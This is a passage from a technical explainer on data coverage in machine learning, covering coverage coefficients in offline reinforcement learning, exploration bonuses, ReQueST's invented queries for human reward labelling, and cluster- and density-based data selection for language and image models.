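Disturbances helped up to 0.2 and did harm beyond that, probably because the demonstrations became too thinly spread. Variety could also make up for quantity, as 50 demonstrations at 0.2 did better than 200 at 0.1. A closer match between training and test conditions doesn't fully explain this, because when the test disturbances were only 0.05, 50 demonstrations at 0.2 gave 70% success, while 200 at 0.05 gave 56%.

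The evidence about inconsistent actions is more mixed than Belkhale and colleagues suggest. At the two lower levels in the table, policies trained on the noisy expert did as well as those trained on the disturbed arm, or better. Training on the disturbed arm gave better results only at 0.2, and its lead was larger with 50 demonstrations, too few for the errors in the expert's actions to average out. The advantage of disturbed movement was clearer in a simpler task, steering a point past an obstacle. With ten demonstrations and the mildest test disturbances, policies succeeded 90–100% of the time after training on disturbed movement and 78–89% after training on a noisy expert.

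Belkhale and colleagues also examined demonstrations by people of varying skill. For the nut task, the best set led to 58% success and the worst to 2%. The worst set had the least variation in action between nearby states, so this measure of consistency did not reveal the problem. Its operators had gripped the nut in different places, and comparing one action at a time does not show this difference in strategy. Its demonstrations also averaged 350 steps instead of 150, which gave errors longer to compound. The best set had twice as many demonstrations as the worst, so skill cannot explain the whole gap.

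The same problem can arise when several experts answer questions about novel states. If one driver stops at a flooded patch and another edges round it, the learner may average the two responses and drive through the edge of the water. The experts should agree on a strategy before labelling.

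## Covering states and actions through exploration and invented queries

In methods such as DAgger, an expert labels states with the right action, so the examples only need to cover the states. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right action. The agent tries an action, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went) and works out from many trials which actions are best. A trial gives no direct information about the actions the agent didn't take.

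Suppose a driving system's records contain 1,000 encounters with the same flooded road, and the car stopped every time. Any measure of novelty over states would rate the flood as thoroughly familiar, but the records contain nothing about what happens if the car drives on slowly. Density therefore has to be measured over states and actions together:

d(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s)

Here d(s) is the share of the records in state s, and π(a | s) is the fraction of those records in which the car took action a. If floods make up 1% of the records and the car always stopped at them, the density of stopping at a flood is 0.01 and the density of driving on is zero.

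The gap does the most harm in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records. The agent has to estimate the rewards for actions it has never seen, then picks the action with the highest estimate. It therefore tends to pick untried actions whose rewards it has overestimated, and it can't correct those estimates by trying the actions.

### The coverage coefficient

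Theorists measure how well a set of records covers a policy with the coverage coefficient, also called the concentrability coefficient:

C = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states s and actions a

The numerator is the probability that the target policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and μ is the probability of the same pair in the data. For a task with several steps, C is the largest ratio at any step.

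With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 pairs, so uniform data give each pair a probability of 1/40. A policy's probability for any pair is at most 1, so C is at most 40. It reaches 40 only for a policy that is certain to be in one state and take one action. A policy that visits all ten states equally often, with a fixed action in each, has C = 0.1/0.025 = 4. If the data instead omit any pair that the policy uses, the ratio divides by zero and C is infinite.

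The coefficient enters bounds on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed a cautious algorithm that judges actions by a low estimate of their value. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the length of the task, its shortfall is at most about

√(S · C / N)

where S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps and C is the coefficient for the best policy. Raising C from 4 to 40 therefore means collecting ten times as much data for the same guarantee. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that gathered the data.

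The coefficient C is smallest, at 1, when the data come from the target policy itself. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the shortfall then shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. Matching is therefore better for developers who can record the best policy in action. Developers who don't know the best policy can use uniform data, which keep C at or below 40 whichever policy turns out to be best.

The coefficient applies to single steps, so coverage requires far less data than it would if it applied to whole sequences of actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of a task with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. A method that reweights whole sequences needs data that cover all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences over 20 steps, and the largest weight on a sequence is also 2²⁰. For a method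 that learns the effect of each action separately, the coefficient is only 2, because every sequence passes through the same state.

### The best data to cover every policy

Uniform data do not always give the best coverage. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define *coverability* as the smallest coefficient that any data could achieve across all policies under consideration. Coverability is at most the number of states times the number of actions, and it can be much less when some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does.

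For example, suppose the weather produces the earlier mix of 90% dry, 9% wet and 1% flooded roads, and on each road the car either stops or drives on. No policy can put the car on a flooded road more than 1% of the time. If the records follow the weather but split evenly between the two actions, the coefficient for the worst policy is 2, the lowest possible value. Records spread evenly over the six pairs of road condition and action give 0.9/(1/6), or 5.4. By this measure, the best records match the frequencies of the conditions the car can't influence and cover the actions it can choose.

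This holds only while the weather stays the same. If the car moves to the wetter region described earlier, where a fifth of roads are flooded, the coefficient is 0.2/0.005, or 40, for records matched to the old weather and 3 for the uniform records. Here too, the argument for covering rare conditions evenly depends on distribution shift.

Xie and colleagues also proved that low coverability helps an agent that gathers its own data, even if it doesn't know in advance which data would be best. Under suitable assumptions about how the agent represents rewards, its total shortfall over T attempts grows roughly as H√(C·T), where H is the number of steps in an attempt and C is now the coverability. So the average shortfall per attempt falls roughly as 1/√T.

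The existence of data that cover only the best policy does not help in this way. The best policy would always generate such data, but the agent still has to find that policy.

### When the coefficient is too strict

The coefficient depends entirely on the worst pair, however little that pair affects the average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy takes one unrecorded action in 0.1% of its one-step decisions. The coefficient is infinite, yet this action can lower the average reward per decision by at most 0.001. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) gives a one-step example with three actions in which the ratio is infinite but a guarantee still holds. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns the worst environment when nothing more is known about it.

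Some analyses use the average squared ratio over the data instead of the maximum ratio. If a pair makes up 1% of the policy's steps but only 0.001% of the data, its ratio is 1,000. If every other pair is about as common in the data as in the policy's steps, the average squared ratio is about 11.

The coefficient also treats every pair as separate, even if the learner can apply what it knows about one to another. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) therefore measures coverage in feature space. If the reward depends on speed and water depth in a simple linear way, records that vary in both can be enough without containing every combination. Data that span every direction in feature space can be enough for ordinary supervised learning, but *A Tutorial* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning needs a different condition. It also notes that covering every policy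 is very demanding. In the board game Go, almost any position could be reached under some policy.

The coefficient for the best policy is also hard to calculate in practice, because it depends on which states and actions that policy reaches, which the developers don't yet know. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests approximate substitutes, including estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes.

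### How an agent can seek coverage

An agent has to reach a new state by acting, perhaps through many states it already knows, rather than select it from a pool. The usual approach is to add a bonus for unfamiliar experience to the reward and train the agent to maximise the total, so that it will pass through familiar states to reach something new.

The simplest bonus uses visit counts:

bonus(s, a) = β / √N(s, a)

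N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average falls as 1/√N. After 1,000 stops at the flood and one attempt to drive on, the bonus is about 0.03β for stopping and β for driving on. Counting only states would give both actions the same bonus.

Counting fails with camera images, because almost every frame is new. Pseudo-counts get round this with a density model. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a frame, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on that frame once more. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of observations. Solving for N gives

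N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.01 and one more view raises it to 0.010989, the frame has a pseudo-count of 10, even if the car has never seen that exact frame. If one more view barely changes the probability, the pseudo-count is high. The estimate is only as accurate as the density model, and deep generative models can assign high densities to unfamiliar images.

An agent can also maximise the entropy of the states it visits:

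H = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

An agent that spends 70% of its time in one of four areas and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 1.36 bits. Dividing its time equally gives 2 bits, the maximum. With continuous states, the agent can earn a reward based on the distance from each state to its nearest neighbours among the states visited, since a large distance means a low density. Because this entropy covers only states, an agent could visit every area evenly and still leave many actions untried.

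### Training on exploratory data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested whether exploration without any task produces useful training data. Their framework, ExORL, has three steps:

1. An agent explores a simulated environment without receiving any task reward.
2. The researchers calculate the reward that each recorded step would have earned in a chosen task.
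3. A second agent learns the task from these records alone.

They tried nine ways of exploring, including random actions, two methods designed to cover states evenly, and three that target prediction errors or disagreement between models. Most datasets contained a million steps. For the third step, they compared five algorithms. One was TD3, a standard algorithm designed for agents that keep collecting their own data, and three had safeguards for learning from fixed records.

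Plain TD3 usually did best on the exploratory data, but a version with a safeguard did best on data from an agent that had been learning a particular task. The safeguards keep a policy close to the recorded actions, which is sensible when the records are narrow but limits the policy when they are broad and mostly irrelevant to the task.

The exploratory data were also more reusable. For a simulated two-legged walker, Yarats and colleagues compared them with data from an agent learning to stand. Across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), TD3 did 106% better on average with the exploratory data. On new tasks, a mixture with only a quarter exploratory data gave nearly the same results as exploratory data alone, so a project may be able to keep mostly task-specific data and still gain most of the benefit.

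The experiments give stronger evidence for varied data than for any particular measure of novelty. On the walker, the three kinds of exploration gave similar results, and with larger datasets a method based on prediction error did best. On a robot arm that had to reach a target, random actions beat all eight exploration methods. The methods that explored more widely had sent the arm far outside its workspace, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. The second stage also calculated rewards automatically, and having a person judge every recorded step would take much more work.

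Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, ran a related test on 31 simulated tasks. Each agent learned a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and trained its policy on imagined runs inside that model. One agent collected its own data while learning a task. A second, "passive" agent learned from the first agent's complete records but often did worse. In a simple maze, places on the first agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in those records, compared with 54.5 times for places on the passive agent's route. The passive agent's policy had drifted into areas that the first agent had little reason to visit, and the passive agent couldn't collect data there to correct it.

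Exploratory data generally reduced this problem. But agents trained only on exploratory data did much worse than agents trained on task data on two hard tasks: running with a four-legged robot, and picking up and placing an object with a robot arm. For the running robot, rewarding the data-collecting agent for both the task and exploration worked better than either reward alone. ExORL's finding that exploration helps offline learning therefore also held for a different kind of agent, but pure exploration worked poorly when success required reaching far into one part of the state space.

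Chen and colleagues also let the passive agent collect a little data of its own. Adding 10% recovered most of the lost performance. They then allowed new data only when the world model's error on the agent's current runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the records, which achieved similar results with an average of 5.67% added data. *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement* (2024) describes another targeted method, which collects new runs where the existing records leave the agent unsure. In mazes and movement tasks, it performed better with less new data than ordinary fine-tuning, which kept collecting runs much like the old ones.

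### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for novelty can become stuck in front of something that is always new and never useful. The standard example is a television showing random static in a maze. If the agent gets a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next, it soon stops getting one in the corridors, because it learns to predict them, but it keeps getting one from the static. When a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. A car rewarded in this way might seek out moving leaves or rain on the windscreen rather than an unexplored road.

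Researchers have proposed several cures:

- **Reward disagreement instead of error.** Several models trained on the static should all come to predict 0.5, so their disagreement disappears although their error does not. Chen and colleagues used this kind of bonus. It works less well if the models keep disagreeing about inputs that are merely hard, as the object detectors in Jiang and colleagues' experiment did.
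- **Ignore what the agent can't affect.** One network learns to work out which action the agent took from the states before and after it. Its features have no need to represent static, so the agent predicts only these features. The cure fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then do affect the picture.
- **Predict something that isn't random.** Random network distillation does this, because its target network never changes. But every frame of static is still new, and the error will fall only if the predictor generalises from one frame of static to another.
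- **Reward progress.** The agent earns a bonus when its error falls, and static soon stops producing any improvement. The difficulty is to measure slow progress reliably when the errors themselves are noisy.

Counts and entropy have the same weakness unless the features leave out the static. Each new picture of static has a visit count of zero, and endless different pictures raise the entropy of the states visited.

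The coverage coefficient avoids this weakness because, once an agent is watching the television, a given picture has the same probability whichever policy led the agent there, so that probability cancels out of the ratio. Xie and colleagues show that when a small number of hidden states determine what happens, coverability depends on that number and not on the number of possible images. Random pictures therefore need not make good coverage harder to achieve, even though they can distort a bonus meant to produce it.

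### Inventing behaviour for a person to judge

Exploration is a more serious problem for a real car, which should not have to drive into deep water to learn that doing so is dangerous. There may also be no formula for the reward, so people have to judge the agent's behaviour, and they can judge only what they see. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues noted in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that random exploration covers the states poorly and leaves people with little to teach the agent. In two games known to be hard to explore, agents that learned only from comparisons between short clips of play made no progress.

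Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed inventing the behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on records of the environment, so that it can estimate how likely any sequence of states and actions is.
2. Use the model to invent sequences that score highly on four criteria, one sequence for each.
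3. Ask the user to label every step of these sequences as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several networks, together called the reward model, to predict the labels, and return to step 2 until the user is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans ahead using the predicted rewards.

The table gives the purpose of each criterion and the kind of sequence it produced in a car-racing game.

| Criterion | Purpose | Invented racing behaviour |
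|---|---|---|
| High disagreement among the networks | Find labels likely to change the predictions | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Expose bad behaviour that the model rates as good | Follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
| High novelty | Widen the range of the training data | Stands still |

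The novelty of an invented sequence τ is

novelty(τ) = the average of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖)

where s is a state in τ, s′ is a state in a labelled sequence, and f gives a state's position in feature space. The average covers all such pairs, with equal weight for each labelled sequence. The score is −1 if all the states are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

This score differs from the distance to the nearest label. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled sequences of one state each, and a candidate is identical to one of them but far from the rest. Its distance to the nearest label is zero, the lowest possible novelty, but the formula gives it −0.001, which is almost the highest possible score. The formula may therefore allow near-repeats of unusual queries once there are many labels.

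It also compares only states, not actions. That was enough for the navigation task described below, where the label depended only on the position the agent reached, but it would not be enough if the same state could be safe after one action and unsafe after another.

Left unchecked, the search for high scores can produce meaningless images. ReQueST therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the score on one criterion and p is the sequence's likelihood under the generative model. The second term is a penalty on unrealistic sequences, and λ sets its strength. Suppose one sequence has a score of 0.9 and a log likelihood of −20, and another has 0.5 and −5. With λ = 0 the first wins. With λ = 0.1 the totals are −1.1 and 0, so the second wins. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for a stricter version, which allows only sequences that follow the model's own predictions of what happens next.

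### Testing ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with programs that knew the true rewards in place of human users.

- **Digits.** The training environment contained only handwritten fives to nines, and the test contained only zeros to fours. The method invented images for the user to name, using just the disagreement and novelty criteria.
- **Navigation.** The agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It started at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test, so it had to get round the trap.
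- **Racing.** The agent saw images of a car from above and had to cover as much road as possible without driving onto the grass. Training and test conditions were the same.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) compared ReQueST with collecting real behaviour in the training environment, either by acting at random or by following the policy that the current reward model rated best. ReQueST did better on all three tests. In the paper's charts, its success rate in navigation settled at around 60–80% and its crash rate fell to zero. The other methods never succeeded and crashed in roughly 70–90% of attempts. In racing, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

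The setup of the first two comparisons strongly favoured ReQueST. Its generative model for digits had trained on images of all ten, while the other methods could query only fives to nines. In navigation, an agent starting at the lower left would rarely come across the trap. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under training conditions instead, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes did worse. Its advantage on these tasks therefore came from covering inputs absent from the training conditions.

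Random samples from the same generative model are a fairer baseline for the four criteria. ReQueST still learned faster than this baseline on digits and navigation, and it did considerably better in racing, so some of the benefit came from choosing the queries and not just from being able to invent them.

The best strength for the realism penalty also depended on the shift between training and test conditions. On digits, a moderate penalty worked best. Navigation required no penalty (λ = 0), but the researchers had designed that task so that realistic queries from the training start would fail. In racing, where training and test conditions were the same, the strictest penalty worked best and unrealistic queries hurt performance. The simulated users could label even very odd images, so the experiments did not measure how often a person would be unable to judge one.

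Reddy and colleagues then removed one criterion at a time. Removing disagreement hurt performance on digits and navigation. Removing the preference for low predicted reward hurt most in racing, where unsafe states were rare unless the method looked for them. The evidence for novelty was weakest. Removing it did no harm in navigation. On digits, removing it hurt performance when there were few labels but helped later, because the novel images were grainy and showed the same few digits.

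That early benefit fits the reason for including novelty, since a reward model with few labels can't estimate its own uncertainty well. The invented behaviours show why the benefit didn't last. In navigation, the novel queries moved to the corners of the square, so the model learned that the goal and the trap did not extend that far. In racing, the car stood still because most cars in the training data were moving, and labelling this behaviour taught the model little about where to drive.

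### Human users

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours moving around the arena to provide data for the environment model. A contractor spent another 10 hours labelling invented clips, drawing a curve to show how good the behaviour was at each moment.

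ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20 compared with a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors. The trade-off was somewhat lower performance, as ReQueST collected two apples on average while the standard agent collected all three. Removing the contractors' falls from the data did not significantly change how safely the final agent behaved.

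Rahtz and colleagues did not test the novelty criterion. They began with 500 random clips and then added 200 invented to have high or low predicted reward. To get coverage, they instead told the contractors to explore the arena rather than just collect apples. The contractors could press only a few keys, so the researchers also varied the size of each movement at random to cover the actions as well as the states.

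The approach is harder to apply when there is no safe way to get close to danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain.

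## Selecting data for language models and other general-purpose models

Developers of a language model know less about what it will have to do than developers of a driving system, because one user may want a poem and the next a tax calculation. Such open-ended use has no single operating distribution for the training data to match. The proportions of text on the web are a poor substitute, since the number of pages about a subject is a weak guide to how many people will ask about it. This seems to favour coverage, but a web-scale pool also contains a lot of junk, and much of it is rare in the sense that no other page resembles it.

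During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, often chosen from collections that already have answers. Selecting fewer examples therefore mainly saves computation rather than labeling work. Strictly speaking, this is data selection and not active learning, but many of the same rules apply.

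### Sampling rare text more often

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested inverse-density sampling on C4, a collection of web text with 184 billion tokens. Its method, Density, embeds each text with a pretrained language model, then estimates the density around the text by adding up its similarities to the other texts.

They pretrained two sizes of the T5 model on the selected text. Each run processed 524 billion tokens, so a model with a fifth of C4 went through its text about 14 times, while a model with all of C4 did so about three times. The scores below average the results of 111 tests. A score of 0 means the model did as well as one of the same size trained on all of C4, and 100 means it did as well as the next larger size.

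Two of the rules in the table score texts by quality. One keeps texts with low perplexity, which a language model can predict well. The other, Ask-LLM, scores a text by the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the text is informative and well formatted.

| Selection rule | Share of C4 kept | T5-Small | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | −0.2 | −6.5 |
| Density | 20% | −2.1 | 2.8 |
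| Removing near-duplicates | 25% | −4.5 | −20.5 |
| Low perplexity | 20% | −7.8 | −32.7 |
| Ask-LLM | 20% | 4.2 | 33.0 |

With T5-Large, density sampling beat random selection and did slightly better than training on all the text. With T5-Small it did slightly worse than both, so the benefit isn't reliable. Ask-LLM did best with both models. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that sampling for coverage can match the performance of training on the full data, while filtering for quality can exceed it. That makes sense if some of the text in C4 harms the model, because an evenly spread sample still includes a little of that text.

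Selecting only the texts with the lowest density worked poorly because such a sample lacks the common material that a model also needs.

### How quality filters treat rare text

Suppose that 98% of a pool is common text, 1% is rare but useful text, and 1% is junk, and that the rare text and the junk each have a hundredth of the common text's density. Sampling in proportion to 1/density makes each of the three about a third of the selection. If developers then add a filter that removes 90% of the junk, the makeup of the selection depends on whether the filter also removes 90% of the rare useful text.

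| | Common | Rare and useful | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Inverse-density sample | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| With a filter that rejects anything unusual | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| With a filter that rejects only junk | 47% | 48% | 5% |

A filter that rejects anything unusual removes most of the examples that the sampling rule is meant to select. Filters that keep only low-perplexity text tend to do this, because rare text is hard to predict. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a detailed text about an art installation in Manchester that had a high perplexity although it was informative and well written. Such filters can also keep nonsense that repeats the same phrase, since repetition is easy to predict. The generative image models described earlier failed in a similar way when they gave simple, unfamiliar images high likelihoods.

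Ask-LLM is closer to the filter in the last row. Its scores did not correlate with perplexity, and it kept niche texts that the perplexity filter rejected. Running a language model on every text takes a lot of compute, but even a rater with 60 million parameters produced better results for T5-Large than perplexity filtering with any of the scoring models tested.

A rater can be biased too. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that filtering can favour some styles of supervision over others. Ask-LLM is instructed to look for well-formatted text, so it may reject useful chat logs or rough notes, and later sampling from the filtered data cannot restore that coverage. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing the share of text the filter removes from each cluster and reading samples from the clusters that lose the largest share.

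### Balancing clusters of images

Image models that learn without labels can also suffer from an unbalanced pool. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that the training data for such models should be large, diverse and balanced. Their method clusters the pool with k-means, clusters the resulting centres, and repeats this several times. It then takes a balanced sample from the hierarchy of clusters.

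A single round of clustering isn't enough because k-means puts more clusters where there are more examples. In theory, when there are many clusters, the density of their centres is proportional to

p^(d/(d+2))

where p is the pool's density and d is the number of dimensions. If d is 20 and one region is 100 times as dense as another, it still has about 66 times as many clusters for its size. Drawing one example from each would barely correct the imbalance. Each further round of clustering raises the density to the same power again, and after five rounds the ratio is down to about 17.

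Vo and colleagues built collections of web images, of satellite images and of text this way. Features learned from these collections were better than features learned from the uncurated data, and at least as good as features learned from hand-curated collections.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used five levels of clusters to reduce about 17 billion Instagram images to 1.7 billion. They also retrieved images similar to those in chosen datasets, which is a form of matching, and added some public datasets directly. To compare these sources, they trained a model on each for a fifth of the usual number of steps. The table gives scores out of 100 for recognising objects in ImageNet and ObjectNet, species in iNaturalist, and landmarks in Paris.

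| Training images | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear classifier | ObjectNet | iNaturalist | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced clusters | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved to match | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Balancing helped greatly on landmarks and species but barely on ImageNet. Retrieval did better than balancing on ImageNet and iNaturalist, and worse on the other two tests. The mixture scored highest on every test, although its ImageNet scores aren't a fair comparison because it contained ImageNet's training images. On the other tests, it beat the better single method by at most one point. Including some data chosen for expected uses therefore helped even a general-purpose model.

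Balancing can also run out of rare examples. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen, 2025) found that, in a collection of pathology images, any subset larger than 1% of the data exhausted the smallest top-level clusters and so remained unbalanced. The driving pool has only forty flood frames, so a balanced sample can include at most forty, even if it reserves more places for them.

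Recent work on satellite images shows how much data selection depends on the feature space. In *Less Is More* (2026), models trained on a random 1% of the archive scored 0.9 points lower in classification than those trained on the full archive, and 2.2 points lower in segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which kind of land). Models trained on 1% chosen by hierarchical k-means, with features from a network called UniverSat, scored 0.4 points higher than those trained on the full archive on both tasks. Another method removes near-duplicates, and the choice of network changed which images it removed. Open water made up 33% of the full archive. After near-duplicates were removed, it made up 30% with features from DINOv2, a network for ordinary colour images, and 12% with features from UniverSat.

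### Coverage and difficulty in fine-tuning

*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) argues that coverage matters more than difficulty when developers choose examples for fine-tuning a language model. The researchers first tested five measures of difficulty, such as how badly the model predicts an example and how much its confidence in the right answer varies during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Choosing examples at random consistently worked about as well as choosing them by difficulty, and often worked better.

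To find out why, they measured how closely each selection resembled the whole dataset. They took each example's features from the model's last layer, grouped the examples with k-means, and calculated the share of the dataset in each cluster, P, and the share of the selection in each cluster, Q. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before. The result, measured in bits, is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets share no clusters. Random selection always had the lowest average divergence. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so selections that resembled the dataset more closely tended to give better accuracy.

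This measures how closely two distributions match, although Pandia and colleagues call it a measure of coverage. Suppose the earlier mix of 90% dry, 9% wet and 1% flooded roads has one cluster for each type. A selection with equal numbers of all three has a divergence of 0.29 bits, while a selection with only dry roads has a divergence of 0.05 bits. By this measure, the second selection has far better coverage, even though it contains no wet or flooded roads.

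The correlations are also weaker evidence for matching than they appear. They combine selections of different sizes, and a selection of 75% of the data will resemble the whole more closely and train a better model than a selection of 1%. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, which also favours matching. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether low divergence causes the higher accuracy.

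Their own selection method draws equally from clusters, whatever their size. It makes as many clusters as there are examples to select and picks one example at random from each. On the three sets of questions, this did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a fine-tuning collection that covers many subjects and kinds of task. The table gives OLMo 2 7B's scores on MMLU (exam-style questions), BBH (reasoning problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), with the score from training on all 50,000 examples in brackets.

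| Test | Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (62.2) | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| | One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| BBH (48.5) | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| | One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (45.9) | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| | One per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

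With 5% of the data, the cluster method scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for all the data. MMLU is not a sensitive test here, since a random 1% came within 1.3 points of the full-data score. On HumanEval, every selection scored well below the 45.9 achieved with all the data. The cluster method was 4.7 points behind random selection with 5% of the data but ahead from 10% onwards. Much of this difference could be noise, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the score for random selection fell by 5.4 points and then recovered as the data grew from 5% to 15%.

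Choosing only difficult examples can fail badly when the budget is small. With 1% of the data, selecting the examples with the highest perplexity gave a score of 11.5 on BBH, while random selection gave 47.4. Picking the highest-perplexity example in each cluster was no better than picking a random one.

The evidence about novelty is much weaker, because Pandia and colleagues did not test a rule for selecting unusual examples. Drawing one example per cluster gives sparse regions a larger share of the sample than random selection does. But according to the formula for k-means, this effect is small when the data have many dimensions, which may be one reason the two methods gave such similar results. Pandia and colleagues suggest another reason, that a random sample already covers a dataset well if all the examples in the dataset are of one kind.

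### Measuring diversity in instruction data

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions uses pairs of requests and good responses. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Yang, Nan and colleagues compared 11 ways to measure how varied a collection of these pairs is. They built 53 collections of 10,000 examples using different selection rules, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each, and checked which measures best predicted the quality of the fine-tuned models' answers.

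Measures based on vocabulary were poor predictors of model quality, because good and bad collections used similarly varied words. Adding up the distances between all pairs of examples failed to detect repetition, since pairs that were far apart dominated the total. Measures of how well a collection represented the whole pool underrated farthest-first selection, and measures based only on distance underrated selections with more examples from dense regions, though both kinds of selection had produced good models.

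Yang and colleagues therefore proposed NovelSum, which adds up the novelty of every example:

novelty(xᵢ) = Σ (1/rank)^α · σ(xⱼ)^β · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over the other examples xⱼ in the collection. The nearest has rank 1, so it counts most. The factor σ is 1 divided by the total distance from xⱼ to its K nearest neighbours in the pool, so it is larger where the pool is denser. Most novelty scores favour sparse regions, but NovelSum stretches distances in dense ones. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing to mathematics and code, where a model can learn different things from two requests with similar embeddings. The aim is to make equal distances represent equal amounts of new information.

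The exponent β sets the balance between coverage and matching. Distances between neighbours shrink as p^(−1/d), so σ grows as p^(1/d), and a set spaced evenly by the adjusted distance has a density of roughly p^β. The set covers the pool evenly when β = 0, follows the square-root rule when β = ½, and matches the pool's proportions when β = 1.

NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with the quality of the fine-tuned models. Some of the collections consisted mostly of duplicates, with as few as 100 different examples, which probably made a high correlation easier to achieve. No selection rule was best for every model. Drawing equally from k-means clusters worked best among the established rules for Llama 3 8B, and farthest-first worked best for Qwen 2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues had removed anomalous examples from the pool beforehand, so farthest-first had fewer outliers to choose.

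Other methods use novelty only to prevent repetition. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks examples by an estimate of how informative they are, then works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one already chosen. An unusual example gets no advantage over an ordinary one if both are different enough from those already chosen. This avoids favouring junk, but a rare subject will be missing if its examples score low for informativeness.

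The balance can also change during training. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) choose a new subset for each pass through the data. Early subsets favour examples with features that are common in the dataset, and later ones favour examples with rare features. The method penalises examples it has already selected many times, so that a few don't dominate. Starting with common features resembles the earlier finding that typical examples help most when labels are few, although here the developers already have all the labels. Most of the tests used image classification, so they don't show whether the schedule suits language models.

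### Breadth in safety training

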